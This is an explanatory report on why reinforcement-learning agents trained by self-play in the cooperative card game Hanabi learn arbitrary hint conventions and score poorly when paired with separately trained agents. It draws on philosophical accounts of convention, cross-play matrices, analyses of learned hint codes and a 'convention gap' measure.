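# Arbitrary conventions learned in self-play and their collapse in cross-play

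## What do self-play, cross-play and convention mean?

Self-play trains an agent for a game by having it play repeatedly with copies of itself and learn from the results. In cooperative games, it often produces agents that play almost perfectly with their own copies but very badly with anyone else, including agents from a separate run of the same program. The best-known case comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game, using three training runs for each of four slightly different network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another.

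The usual explanation is that the agents in each training run had learned their own meanings for moves, so a hint that one agent meant as "play this card" could lead a partner from another run to discard the card.

### Policies, training runs and seeds

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has seen so far. In the Hanabi experiments, a neural network takes the record of the game as that player has seen it and chooses a legal move. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts by playing more or less randomly and receives a numerical reward for how the game goes. The training program then gradually adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

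Training takes a great deal of play (one of the early Hanabi agents went through 20 billion turns). Chance affects the network's starting values, the shuffles of the deck and the moves the agent tries out. A number called the seed fixes all the random choices in one training run. Running the same program with two different seeds therefore gives two independent runs, which produce two different networks.

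Researchers describe these games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. At each moment the game is in some state, and no player sees all of it. Each player chooses actions based on a private history of observations and past actions. The players' combined actions move the game to its next state, and everyone receives the same reward. Because the reward is shared, no player can gain by misleading another. A joint policy is a complete plan for the game, made up of one policy for each player.

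### The rules of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for artificial agents. Most of the evidence on the failure of self-play comes from the two-player form of the game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card they add. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees their partner's hand but never their own.

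On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card must match, and the hint costs one of eight information tokens that the team shares.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, and the team recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it comes next in the stack of its colour, it stays there. If it does not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

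Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out.

Players call the loss of the third life "bombing out". Under the published rules, a team that bombs out scores zero, however many cards it has played. In much of the research the team keeps its points, as in Hu and colleagues' games with human partners. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls the first rule strict scoring and the second partial scoring. The choice hardly affects well-matched pairs, but it can greatly change the score of a badly matched pair, because misread hints lead to wrong plays and each wrong play loses a life. A pair that plays seven cards correctly and then bombs out scores 0 under strict scoring and 7 under partial scoring.

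### How a hint comes to mean more than it says

A team cannot score 25 points by taking hints only literally. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs to know both colour and rank to identify a card. One hint can touch several cards at once, but 29 hints are still too few. So players also infer information from which hint a teammate chooses to give.

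Suppose the table is empty, no red card is in view, and a player is told that exactly one card in their hand is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, and only a 1 is playable, so a player who takes the hint literally should expect the card to fail seven times in ten. But the partner can see the card and would have had little reason to use a token on a red 4 this early, so the player sensibly infers that it is a red 1 and plays it. Bard and colleagues note that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

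Fukushima and colleagues measured how far people go beyond the literal reading of hints. They took 9,017 plays from 425 games on hanab.live, a public Hanabi site, and calculated each play's exact probability of failure given only the content of the hints and the cards in view. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. Agreed meanings can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards would also produce one. The gap is also probably larger than it would be for people in general, because the site's community publishes and teaches a system of hints.

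One pair may treat a colour hint as an instruction to play the card, while another treats it as a warning to keep the card for later and uses rank hints to show which cards to play. Either system can work if both partners follow it. But if a player from the second pair gives a colour hint to a player from the first, the first pair's player plays a card that was meant to be kept, and the team loses a life.

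### Conventions

Most philosophers still start from the account of convention in David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action, more than one combination of choices would suit them, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do. In the standard example, drivers on a two-lane road all need to keep to the same side, but it matters little to them whether that is the left or the right.

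Lewis first defines a convention, roughly, as a regularity in how a population behaves in such a recurring situation, where everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. Driving on the right in the United States meets all three conditions. It also sustains itself, since each day of right-hand driving gives people more reason to expect it the next day.

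The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out a later version of the definition, which adds two requirements. First, the conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Second, there must be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would rather follow if the others followed it. For driving on the right, the alternative is driving on the left. This second requirement makes a convention arbitrary in Lewis's sense.

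Lewis does not require the alternatives to a convention to be equally good. In Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes, the custom was for the original caller to ring back. Having the other person ring back would have worked slightly less well, since the original caller already had the number. In the study of self-play, a convention is called arbitrary only if an equally good alternative exists and nothing in the game favours either one. Hanabi's five colours allow many such conventions, because any scheme that gives red hints one meaning and blue hints another works equally well with the two colours swapped.

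Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge. This idea is useful for learning programs because a given training method may nearly always reach one convention even when another would work equally well.

Neural networks may be able to have conventions, although Lewis wrote about people, who have expectations and preferences. Bard and colleagues call the conventions of a learned policy merely a "convenient abstraction", since their agents do not store agreements explicitly. But in an old objection to Lewis, the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned another that would have served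 them about as well. If he is right, arbitrariness depends on the situation and not on what the participants believe about it, and a pair of programs could be in such a situation too.

Self-play raises a further difficulty, because both partners are the same agent. The philosopher Andrei Marmor held that individuals cannot have conventions with themselves, because they know their own past behaviour. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophy paper, gives the counterexample of Kate, who takes a pill in the middle of the night and tips over the bottle so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. A tipped bottle could just as well have meant that she had not taken the pill. Two copies of a Hanabi agent are in much the same position as Kate at night and in the morning. They share one policy, but one copy sees the card and the other has to decide whether to play it.

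In this report, a convention is a regularity shared by partners that gives an action a meaning or settles a choice among alternatives. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) similarly defines conventions as regularities that give an action meaning beyond its direct effect.

### Self-play scores, cross-play scores and the gap

Write J(A,B) for the average score when agent A takes the first seat and agent B the second. The self-play return of A is J(A,A), the score of A with its own copy. Cross-play means testing together agents that were trained separately. Since the two seats may call for different behaviour, the cross-play return of a pair is the mean over both seatings:

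XP(A,B) = ½ [J(A,B) + J(B,A)]

A toy game called Cat and Dog, which Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use as a test, shows the two quantities coming apart. Alice sees a cat or a dog. Bob must guess which it is, for 10 points if the guess is right and minus 10 if it is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal directly. (Each can also bail out for a point or less.)

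If agent A uses "on" for cat and agent B uses "on" for dog, J(A,A) and J(B,B) are both 10, the best possible score. In cross-play every signal produces the wrong guess, whichever agent sends it, so XP(A,B) is minus 10. An agent that always removes the wall scores only 5 with a copy of itself, but it also scores 5 with any partner that names the animal in view.

With more than two agents, the scores form a cross-play matrix. Rows stand for the agent in the first seat and columns for the agent in the second. The diagonal then holds the self-play scores. Here is an invented example for three Hanabi agents from three seeds:

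| First seat | A in second seat | B in second seat | C in second seat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A** | 24 | 3 | 10 |
| **B** | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| **C** | 12 | 5 | 25 |

The average self-play score is (24 + 23 + 25) / 3 = 24. The average cross-play score is the mean of the other six entries, (3 + 10 + 1 + 5 + 12 + 5) / 6 = 6. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference between these averages, 18 points. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the three quantities this way for a training method as a whole.

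The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be small because the agents all play badly. One approach that Hu and colleagues tried without success produced agents that scored 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on incompatible conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal point out that a drop in score does not show what the convention was or where in the game it operated.

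Individual pairs can also score very differently from the cross-play average. In the invented matrix, A and C score 11 points together, while A and B score 2. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of robots that learn through self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. Separately trained robots crash half the time on average, but because each robot's habit is fixed, any given pair either always crashes or never does. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also tend to fall into clusters, so testing only a handful of seeds may miss some clusters.

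The six cross-play entries above are not independent, because they come from only three training runs and one odd run affects four of them. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, therefore proposed a different way to estimate the average and its error. Wolski and colleagues apply it by pairing each seed with only one other seed of the same implementation, which keeps the measurements independent.

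### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose independently trained agents work together the first time they meet. As an example, Hu and colleagues ask what learning rule several car makers should agree on if they develop self-driving cars separately and the cars must handle unrehearsed traffic situations with one another. In the version that Treutlein and colleagues recommend, the designers may agree on the method's high-level ideas but may not share seeds, parameters or code.

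Cross-play between seeds is an easy way to test such a method. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high score on it necessary but not sufficient. If a method's own runs cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with partners from elsewhere. But even runs that work together perfectly may all have learned a convention that no outsider would understand.

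## How far do Hanabi scores fall when separately trained agents are paired?

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for artificial agents in a paper that included two cross-play matrices, one for two-player games and one for four-player games. Most of the agents in the matrices were Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agents (ACHA). In an actor-critic method, one part of the network chooses moves and another estimates how many more points the team will score. Training then strengthens the moves that turn out better than estimated.

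For the two-player game, they ran the same training program fifty times, and about a third of the agents were stuck below 15 points in self-play. The matrix contains only the ten agents with the best scores at the end of training, plus one agent from a different learning method, Rainbow. They included only one Rainbow agent because separate runs had learned nearly the same strategy. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) later gave the scores of five Rainbow agents paired with one another. Each pairing in the matrix played 1,000 games under strict scoring, with a randomly chosen player starting.

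All eleven agents averaged 20 points or more when paired with copies of themselves. Their scores dropped sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other partner. Weak play can't explain the drop, since the agents included the best ten of fifty. The luck of the cards can't explain it either, because the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have pushed an average off, was below 0.09 points for every two-player average.

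In the four-player matrix, one agent played with three copies of another. Bard and colleagues recommend this arrangement because a team with several different partners might fail when those partners clash with each other, which would reveal little about the agent being tested. Scores again fell sharply, even though three of the four players shared the same policy.

Hand-written programs can fail in the same way. Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a rule-based program that works out what its partners know by assuming they are SmartBots too. SmartBot crashed in every game because the ACHA agents made moves that its rules treat as impossible. After some simple repairs, the pairs scored zero.

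### Twelve agents trained with SAD

Hu and colleagues' average of 2.52 comes from stronger agents and longer tests. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduced SAD to deal with a conflict in training. An agent has to try random moves to discover good ones, but its partner learns nothing about the cards from a random move. During training, SAD therefore shows the partner both the move the agent made and the move it would have made if it had not been experimenting.

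Hu and Foerster trained thirteen two-player agents this way, all with the same network design. Their self-play scores averaged 23.87, with a standard error of only 0.03, so the runs looked almost interchangeable. A reader could not tell from these scores that the agents might be incompatible.

For the 2020 matrix, Hu and colleagues trained new agents with four network designs. The designs had one or two ordinary layers before the memory layers, with or without a shortcut around the memory layers. Each pairing played 10,000 games. On average, the 132 cross-play scores are 21.45 points lower than the twelve self-play scores.

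The paper also gives the average without the worst agent, which is 3.02 instead of 2.52. Removing that agent takes 22 entries out of the matrix, and for the average to rise this much, those entries must average less than a tenth of a point. The agent, which scored almost 24 points with its own copy, therefore scored practically zero with the other eleven agents.

The remaining pairs' scores varied widely rather than all falling near 3. If Hu and colleagues calculated their standard error of 0.34 in the usual way from all 132 entries, the individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3.9. Scores can't go below zero, so an average of 2.52 with that much spread means that many pairs scored close to zero while a few did far better.

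### Why there is no single cross-play score for self-play

The same 2020 paper reports a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Hu and colleagues chose this agent, based on its cross-play scores, from those released by Hu and Foerster. They used it as a baseline for their own method in a test with human players.

Hu and colleagues do not say which variant of SAD they used. Hu and Foerster had released two main kinds of SAD agent, plain SAD and a version with an auxiliary task, in which the network also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and colleagues probably used the version with the auxiliary task, because they describe their choice as the state-of-the-art self-play agent, and that version held the two-player record, at 24.08 against 24.01 for plain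 SAD.

The 2020 matrix gives another reason to doubt that it was plain SAD. Of its 132 cross-play entries, 24 pair agents that share a network design and differ only in their seed. The 132 entries sum to about 333 points, so even if every mixed pair had scored zero, the same-design pairs could have averaged no more than 13.9, well short of 20.99. With the auxiliary task, the whole matrix averaged 17.65, so a well-chosen agent could easily reach 21.

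This is still an inference. The released agents came from an earlier round of training that generated data at half the speed, and an agent picked for its cross-play score will do better than a typical one. *Other-Play & Simplified Action Decoder in Hanabi*, a guide to the published code, names only one trained model, a file called "sad_2p_10". The name suggests plain SAD, but nothing in the guide links the file to the human test.

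In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents each, and the agents in each population practised with one another. Pairs from the same population averaged about 23.5, and pairs from different populations averaged about 20, another fairly high score. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, but Hu and colleagues attribute the good result to how seldom the agents gave such hints. They also caution against comparing this result directly with the matrix of twelve, where the settings varied much more.

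The cross-play score of 2.5 for self-play agents is specific to plain SAD with a mix of four network designs. Training the agents differently, using a single network design or choosing a favourable agent can bring the score much closer to the self-play level, though the agents may still disagree about what some hints mean.

### From two players to five

Forkel and colleagues provide the clearest comparison across team sizes. They trained agents with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small, limited steps. Each player learns from its own observations and treats the other players as part of its environment. The method also rewards agents for keeping their choices random, and the entropy coefficient sets the weight of this reward. The scores below come from agents trained with a low coefficient, 0.01. Raising it closes most of the gap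 between self-play and cross-play scores. After training, the agents always played the move they rated most highly.

| Players | Training runs | Different teams possible | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 9.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 21.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.77 |

As the number of players grows, self-play scores hardly change, but cross-play scores fall from 15.45 to almost zero. This is partly because Forkel and colleagues define cross-play as filling every seat with an agent from a different training run, so the number of pairs of separately trained agents rises from one in a team of two to ten in a team of five. The players also share three lives, so one player who keeps misreading hints can end the game for everyone.

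A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk of incompatibility grows with team size. Suppose that any two runs are either fully compatible or not at all, that they are compatible 63% of the time (which would produce the two-player average), and that a team scores only if all its pairs are compatible. If the pairs are independent, the expected scores are about 6.2 for three players, 1.5 for four and 0.2 for five. The real three- and four-player scores are even lower, although the calculation is probably too pessimistic, because if A understands B and B understands C, then A is more likely to understand C. The growing number of pairs therefore explains much of the fall, but probably not all of it.

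Hints may also carry more meaning in larger teams, because everyone sees each hint and a single hint can inform several players at once. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players that Bard and colleagues describe, is an extreme example. It works out a recommended move for every other player, adds the recommendations together as numbers and encodes the total in one hint. Each player can see everyone else's cards, so they can work out the other players' recommended moves and subtract these from the total to find their own. A player who didn't know the code would learn only the hint's literal content.

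WTFWThat, a program based on a related code, averages 24.89 with five players, and Forkel and colleagues' agents come close at 24.09. Scores this high suggest that the learned agents also convey a lot of information with each hint, although we can't tell from the scores how they do it.

Two other papers found low cross-play scores in larger teams. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), agents trained with independent Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, scored well in self-play with three, four and five players but poorly in cross-play. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) used a much smaller deck, with three colours and three ranks, and trained ten IPPO agents for two-player games and ten for four-player games. Their scores fell drastically on average in cross-play and varied more, so the problem is not limited to the full-size game.

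The exact four- and five-player figures in the table are less reliable than their standard errors of 0.02 and 0.01 suggest. Four training runs can form only one four-player team if every seat needs a different run. Forkel and colleagues could seat that team in 24 orders, and the standard error measures how much the score varied between those orders, not how much it would vary across new sets of runs. The five-player figure likewise comes from a single team, in 120 seating orders.

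### How to read a cross-play matrix

A good first step in reading a cross-play matrix is to look for blocks of high scores. Suppose four agents form two groups, A with B and C with D, and pairs score 24 within a group and zero across groups. Only two of the six possible pairs are within a group, so the cross-play average is 8, a score that no pair gets. If the matrix lists the agents of each group next to each other, the groups appear as two square blocks of high scores along the diagonal, but in a different order the same scores can look like noise.

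Wolski and colleagues found such clusters in Yokai, another cooperative game, and trained eight seeds per version of their program to catch them all. Experiments in Hanabi have often used fewer. If half of all training runs led to one convention and half to another, a researcher with four runs would have a one-in-eight chance of getting four agents with the same convention, and the matrix would then show no gap. With eight runs, the chance of getting only one convention would be one in 128.

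Forkel and colleagues' results vary widely between sets of four runs. In their main table, they report a two-player cross-play score of 15.45 for the low entropy coefficient. In an appendix, they report 22.78 for another four runs with the same coefficient and, according to the paper, the same other settings. The gap of more than seven points is far larger than the stated standard errors of 1.89 and 0.79 would suggest. The self-play scores also differ slightly (24.51 and 24.18), so the set-up may have differed in some unreported way. If it did not, the stated errors are much too small.

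The usual error estimates for cross-play scores are suspect because the formula treats the twelve cross-play entries of four agents as separate experiments, even though the entries share agents. Forkel and colleagues show that the ordinary average is still correct in the long run, but the usual estimate of its error is not. Their alternative uses each training run in only one team, so ten independent five-player teams would need fifty runs, each taking more than 100 hours on a graphics processor. They kept the usual formula for their main Hanabi table, partly because the alternative requires so much training and partly to match earlier papers.

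A single bad agent can also pull the average down. Leaving out the worst agent changed the plain SAD average by only half a point, because the other pairs also scored low. In the same paper's matrix for Other-Play, a modified form of self-play, leaving out the worst agent raised the average from 15.32 to 18.28. In one version of Wolski and colleagues' program, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, and 18 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one of those three. Using each agent only once would not remove their influence, because at least two of the four pairs would still include a weak agent, but it would give a more accurate estimate of the error.

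Hu and colleagues sensibly report the average both with and without such an agent. The average with it is what a user of the method should expect from a random run, and the average without it shows whether the other runs agree with each other.

Scores also depend on whether a team that loses its third life keeps its points or, under strict scoring, gets zero. Hu and Foerster used strict scoring, as did Bard and colleagues. The 2020 paper does not state the rule for its matrix, but one agent averaged almost zero with all its partners, which strongly suggests strict scoring. Any 1 is playable at the start of a game, and 15 of the 50 cards are 1s, so even players who choose cards blindly would usually score about a point before losing their third life. The four- and five-player scores of about 0.3 in Forkel and colleagues' table also suggest strict scoring.

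Under strict scoring, a near-zero average shows that a pair almost always loses all three lives, but not how many cards it plays first. In Hu and colleagues' test with people, the released self-play agent played 20 games with human partners, and the teams lost all three lives in 85% of them. They averaged 9.15 points under partial scoring. Under strict scoring, those 17 lost games would have scored zero, so even perfect scores in the other three would have brought the average to only 3.75.

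## What do the learned conventions look like?

Hu and colleagues used a simple table to read the codes of their SAD agents. They had an agent play 1,000 games with a copy of itself and counted how the partner replied to each action. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five ranks. In a response table, each row stands for an action that one player has just taken, and each column for an action that the partner may take next. The entry is the share of times that this reply followed:

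P(partner's next action | my action)

Hu and colleagues published one quarter of the table, the part that pairs hints with plays and discards, for the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and for the partner with which it did worst. The two tables differ sharply. The first agent hints the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner reads that hint as "play your second card". Each code works well when the agent that uses it plays with a copy of itself.

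### How the clash can lose a game

As an invented example, suppose the fifth colour is blue and the only card on the table is a red 1. The partner's first card is another red 1, which is now useless, so the first agent hints blue to get the partner to discard it. The partner plays its second card instead. After each play, the remaining cards move up and a new card takes the fifth place.

| Partner's hand, first to fifth card | Hint | Card the partner plays | Lives left |
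|---|---|---|---:|
| red 1, green 4, blue 3, yellow 2, white 3 | blue | green 4 | 2 |
| red 1, blue 3, yellow 2, white 3, blue 4 | blue | blue 3 | 1 |
| red 1, yellow 2, white 3, blue 4, green 2 | blue | yellow 2 | 0 |

The green, blue and yellow stacks are all empty, so none of these cards fits. The team bombs out after six turns with the useless red 1 still in the partner's hand, and scores one point under partial scoring or none under strict scoring. A real agent might well change its hint after the first mistake, because its policy depends on the game's history. But it has only trained with partners that discard in reply to this hint, so there is little reason to expect a sensible recovery.

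The damage is different when the partner gives the hint. The partner hints blue to get the first agent to play its second card, which is playable, but the first agent discards its first card instead. The team loses no life, but it may lose a card it needs.

### Codes in other agents

An agent may make a certain move often whatever its partner has just done, so a response table can mislead unless readers compare each reply with how common that move is overall. One ACHA agent, from the same family as those in the 2019 matrices, discarded its fourth card on about 10% of all turns, but on 37% to 45% of turns after a colour hint, whichever colour its partner had named. For this agent, any colour hint was largely a suggestion to discard the fourth card. A second ACHA agent used the different colours to show which card to play.

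Rank hints varied too. The first of these agents played its fifth card 64% of the time after a hint of 1s, but usually its fourth card after a hint of 4s or 5s. Other ACHA agents used rank hints to mark cards in other positions as playable. The Rainbow agents, whose separate runs learned nearly the same strategy, gave colour hints a third to a quarter as often as the ACHA agents. They mostly used a rank hint to tell the partner to play the newest card.

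Other-Play, the modified form of self-play, shows each player a randomly recoloured version of the game, so an agent can't learn one private meaning for red and another for blue, but it can still learn a private meaning for colour hints as a group. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Another used colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or gave a colour hint and then a rank hint to make clear which card it meant. Hu and colleagues played with this second agent and found its style unusual for experienced players but easy to understand.

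*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of a learned code. Its agent, BAD, keeps an estimate of what each hidden card could be. After every action, it updates the estimate by working out which hands would have led the acting player's policy to choose that action. Playing with a copy of itself, BAD averaged 24.17 points under partial scoring and got a perfect score in almost 60% of games.

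When one BAD player hinted red or yellow, the other played its newest card on its next turn more than 80% of the time. This uses hints efficiently, since players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. After white or blue hints, the partner discarded its newest card more than 25% of the time. Foerster and colleagues found that all the best agents they studied used two colours to mean "play your newest card".

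David Wu, who wrote the hand-coded Hanabi program FireFlower, went through some of BAD's games together with its running estimates. By default, BAD discards its newest card. Wu noticed that a green hint that doesn't touch this card seems to mean that the card is dangerous to discard, and perhaps that it is a 5. The partner gives such warnings so reliably that if it does almost anything else, the player can infer that its own newest card is safe to discard.

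Wu also saw hints that signaled the order of play. A red or yellow hint that touched several cards tended to mean "play these from newest to oldest", while other hints tended to mean the opposite order. In one game, a discard implied that a certain card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although nobody could use this information at the time.

Foerster and colleagues estimated that about 40% of BAD's information comes from such conventions. They compared how well two sets of estimates matched the players' real hands. The first set used only the literal content of hints and the cards in view, and the second also took account of why the partner had chosen each action.

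### In what sense are these codes inscrutable?

Hu and colleagues call the conventions of their SAD agents "inhuman" and hard for people to understand. Wu, by contrast, found most of BAD's hints sensible and thought people could explain them after studying enough games. Only a few seemed odd to him. He had expected worse, because a learned code could change completely with, say, the turn number modulo 3. A response table would not show such a code, because it averages over all the turns of a game.

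A new partner has neither the agent's own estimates, which Wu could see, nor the 1,000 games per agent that Hu and colleagues had. Nor can a new partner work out the convention from the rules of Hanabi, which treat all five colours alike. In BAD's scheme, a hint of either of two colours means the newest card should be played, hints of two others often lead to its discard, and a hint of the fifth protects it. Swapping the colours around gives 30 equally good versions of this scheme, so even a newcomer who knew everything about it except which colour did what would have a 1-in-30 chance of guessing right.

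Conventions can also build on one another. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a player who receives a "play this card" hint and doesn't play the card, to signal that something else is more urgent. A partner who doesn't know that the hint means "play this card" can't tell that not playing it is a signal.

An observer can therefore work out most of a code from enough recorded games, but a partner playing its first game has to guess.

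### The convention gap

Response tables are good at showing what a particular hint leads to, but they don't put different players on a common scale. The measure that Fukushima and colleagues applied to the hanab.live games does. They call it the convention gap, and it compares how often plays should fail on a literal reading of the hints with how often they do fail:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

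Fukushima and colleagues give an example of such a prediction. A player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so the card is playable if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. After subtracting the cards in view, the player counts eight remaining possibilities: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight are playable, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

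Suppose a player makes five plays with predicted failure rates of 62.5%, 50%, 50%, 37.5% and 0%, and one of them fails. The average prediction is 40% and the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points. The last play can't contribute to the gap because the player was certain that the card would fit. A team that played only such cards would have a gap of zero, however much its players' hints conveyed.

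Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choice of action reveals nothing beyond its literal result. Every deal that fits the record of the game is then equally likely, so the literal calculation is correct. They checked this with simulated partners built to meet the conditions, and the gap over about two million plays was −0.01 points.

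If the first two conditions hold and the gap is clearly above zero, the partner's choices must have carried extra information. But the two players don't have to share a convention. Fukushima and colleagues got gaps as high as +15.5 points when they paired a partner that simply hints playable cards with a program that plays whatever card the hint touched.

The gap also depends on the partner. In recorded games between people and three hand-written programs, people chose plays with similar predicted risk with all three, between 38% and 41%. Their gap was +24.1 points with a program that chose hints by considering what the person should do next and read the person's hints as requests. It was +6.2 points with a program that just gave new information about cards.

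### Agents that use more and more convention

Off-belief learning (Hu et al., 2021) trains an agent to choose its next moves well while assuming that some fixed policy made all past moves. At level 1 that policy is random, so the agent learns to rely almost entirely on a hint's literal content. At each later level, the agent assumes that the policy from the level below made the past moves, which lets it infer more from a partner's choices.

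Level 1 comes close to grounded play, in which a player reads an action only for its literal content. Hu and colleagues found that level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played, a much larger share than for other agents. Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap for five levels, over 1,000 self-play games per level, and compared it with the gap for human pairs.

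| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The higher levels play cards that look much riskier on a literal reading of the hints, yet they fail less often than level 1. Fukushima and Puphal traced most of this to one habit. At level 5, 40.4% of all plays use a card that the partner has just touched with a colour hint. A colour hint doesn't reveal rank, so these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% of them do. They account for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual failures at level 5. In effect, a colour hint has come to mean "this card is playable".

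This habit causes mistakes when the partner doesn't share it. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 still played cards straight after colour hints, and its failure rate on those plays rose to 13.3%. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. This is the same kind of misreading as between the SAD agents, though far milder.

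These results don't automatically apply to SAD or ACHA agents, because the conventions came from off-belief learning rather than plain self-play. Off-belief learning builds conventions from literal play in a fixed order, and agents trained at its higher levels play well together. Fukushima and Puphal paired level-4 and level-5 agents in 25 combinations of training runs, and the average score was 23.80. A large convention gap therefore doesn't imply that separately trained agents will fail together. It shows that partners infer more from actions than the rules convey, but not whether another training run would have led to a different interpretation.

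### Hints that point to another card

The human gap is larger than that of any agent level, even though the human games averaged 18.52 points and level 5 averaged 24.16. In the situations that both groups often meet, their gaps are similar, and the biggest differences come from hints that point to a card they do not touch.

In a move that players on hanab.live call a finesse, one player hints at a card and the partner responds by playing a different card, chosen by its position in the hand under their shared system. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in which a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that no hint had covered. By the literal calculation, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely made this kind of play, and when it did, its results were little better than the literal prediction.

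Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because it interprets every past action through a fixed policy that doesn't use hints this way. Other learned agents can express one. In BAD, a red or yellow hint means the partner should play their newest card, even when the hint touches a different card.

These players could draw on the site's taught system of hints. Even those who had played together only once in the data, and who each appeared in no more than two games, had a gap of +22.1 points, so they seem to have arrived already knowing the system. A second collection of 1,858 games showed a similar overall gap, +27.62, and the same pattern of hints about other cards, but it came from the same site.

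### What happens when a convention is blocked

An agent may show a large gap in some situation without needing the convention it uses there. Fukushima and Puphal tested whether a level-5 agent needed its conventions by blocking plays of a chosen kind. Whenever the agent's preferred move was such a play, it had to take its next-best move instead. They used the same 1,000 decks each time. Because blocking any common move is disruptive, they also blocked plays at random, equally often, for comparison.

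Fukushima and Puphal first blocked the agent from playing a card immediately after a colour hint had touched it. The average score fell by 2.03 points, from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays came a turn later, because the agent could still use the hint. When they stopped it from ever playing a card that only colour hints had touched, the score fell by 5.77 points and the convention gap shrank to +3.5.

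They then divided plays into much finer categories, for example by the age of the card and the number of hint tokens left, and selected the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking these one at a time lowered the score by at most 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking at the same rate. The changes from the eight separate blocks add up to −0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84.

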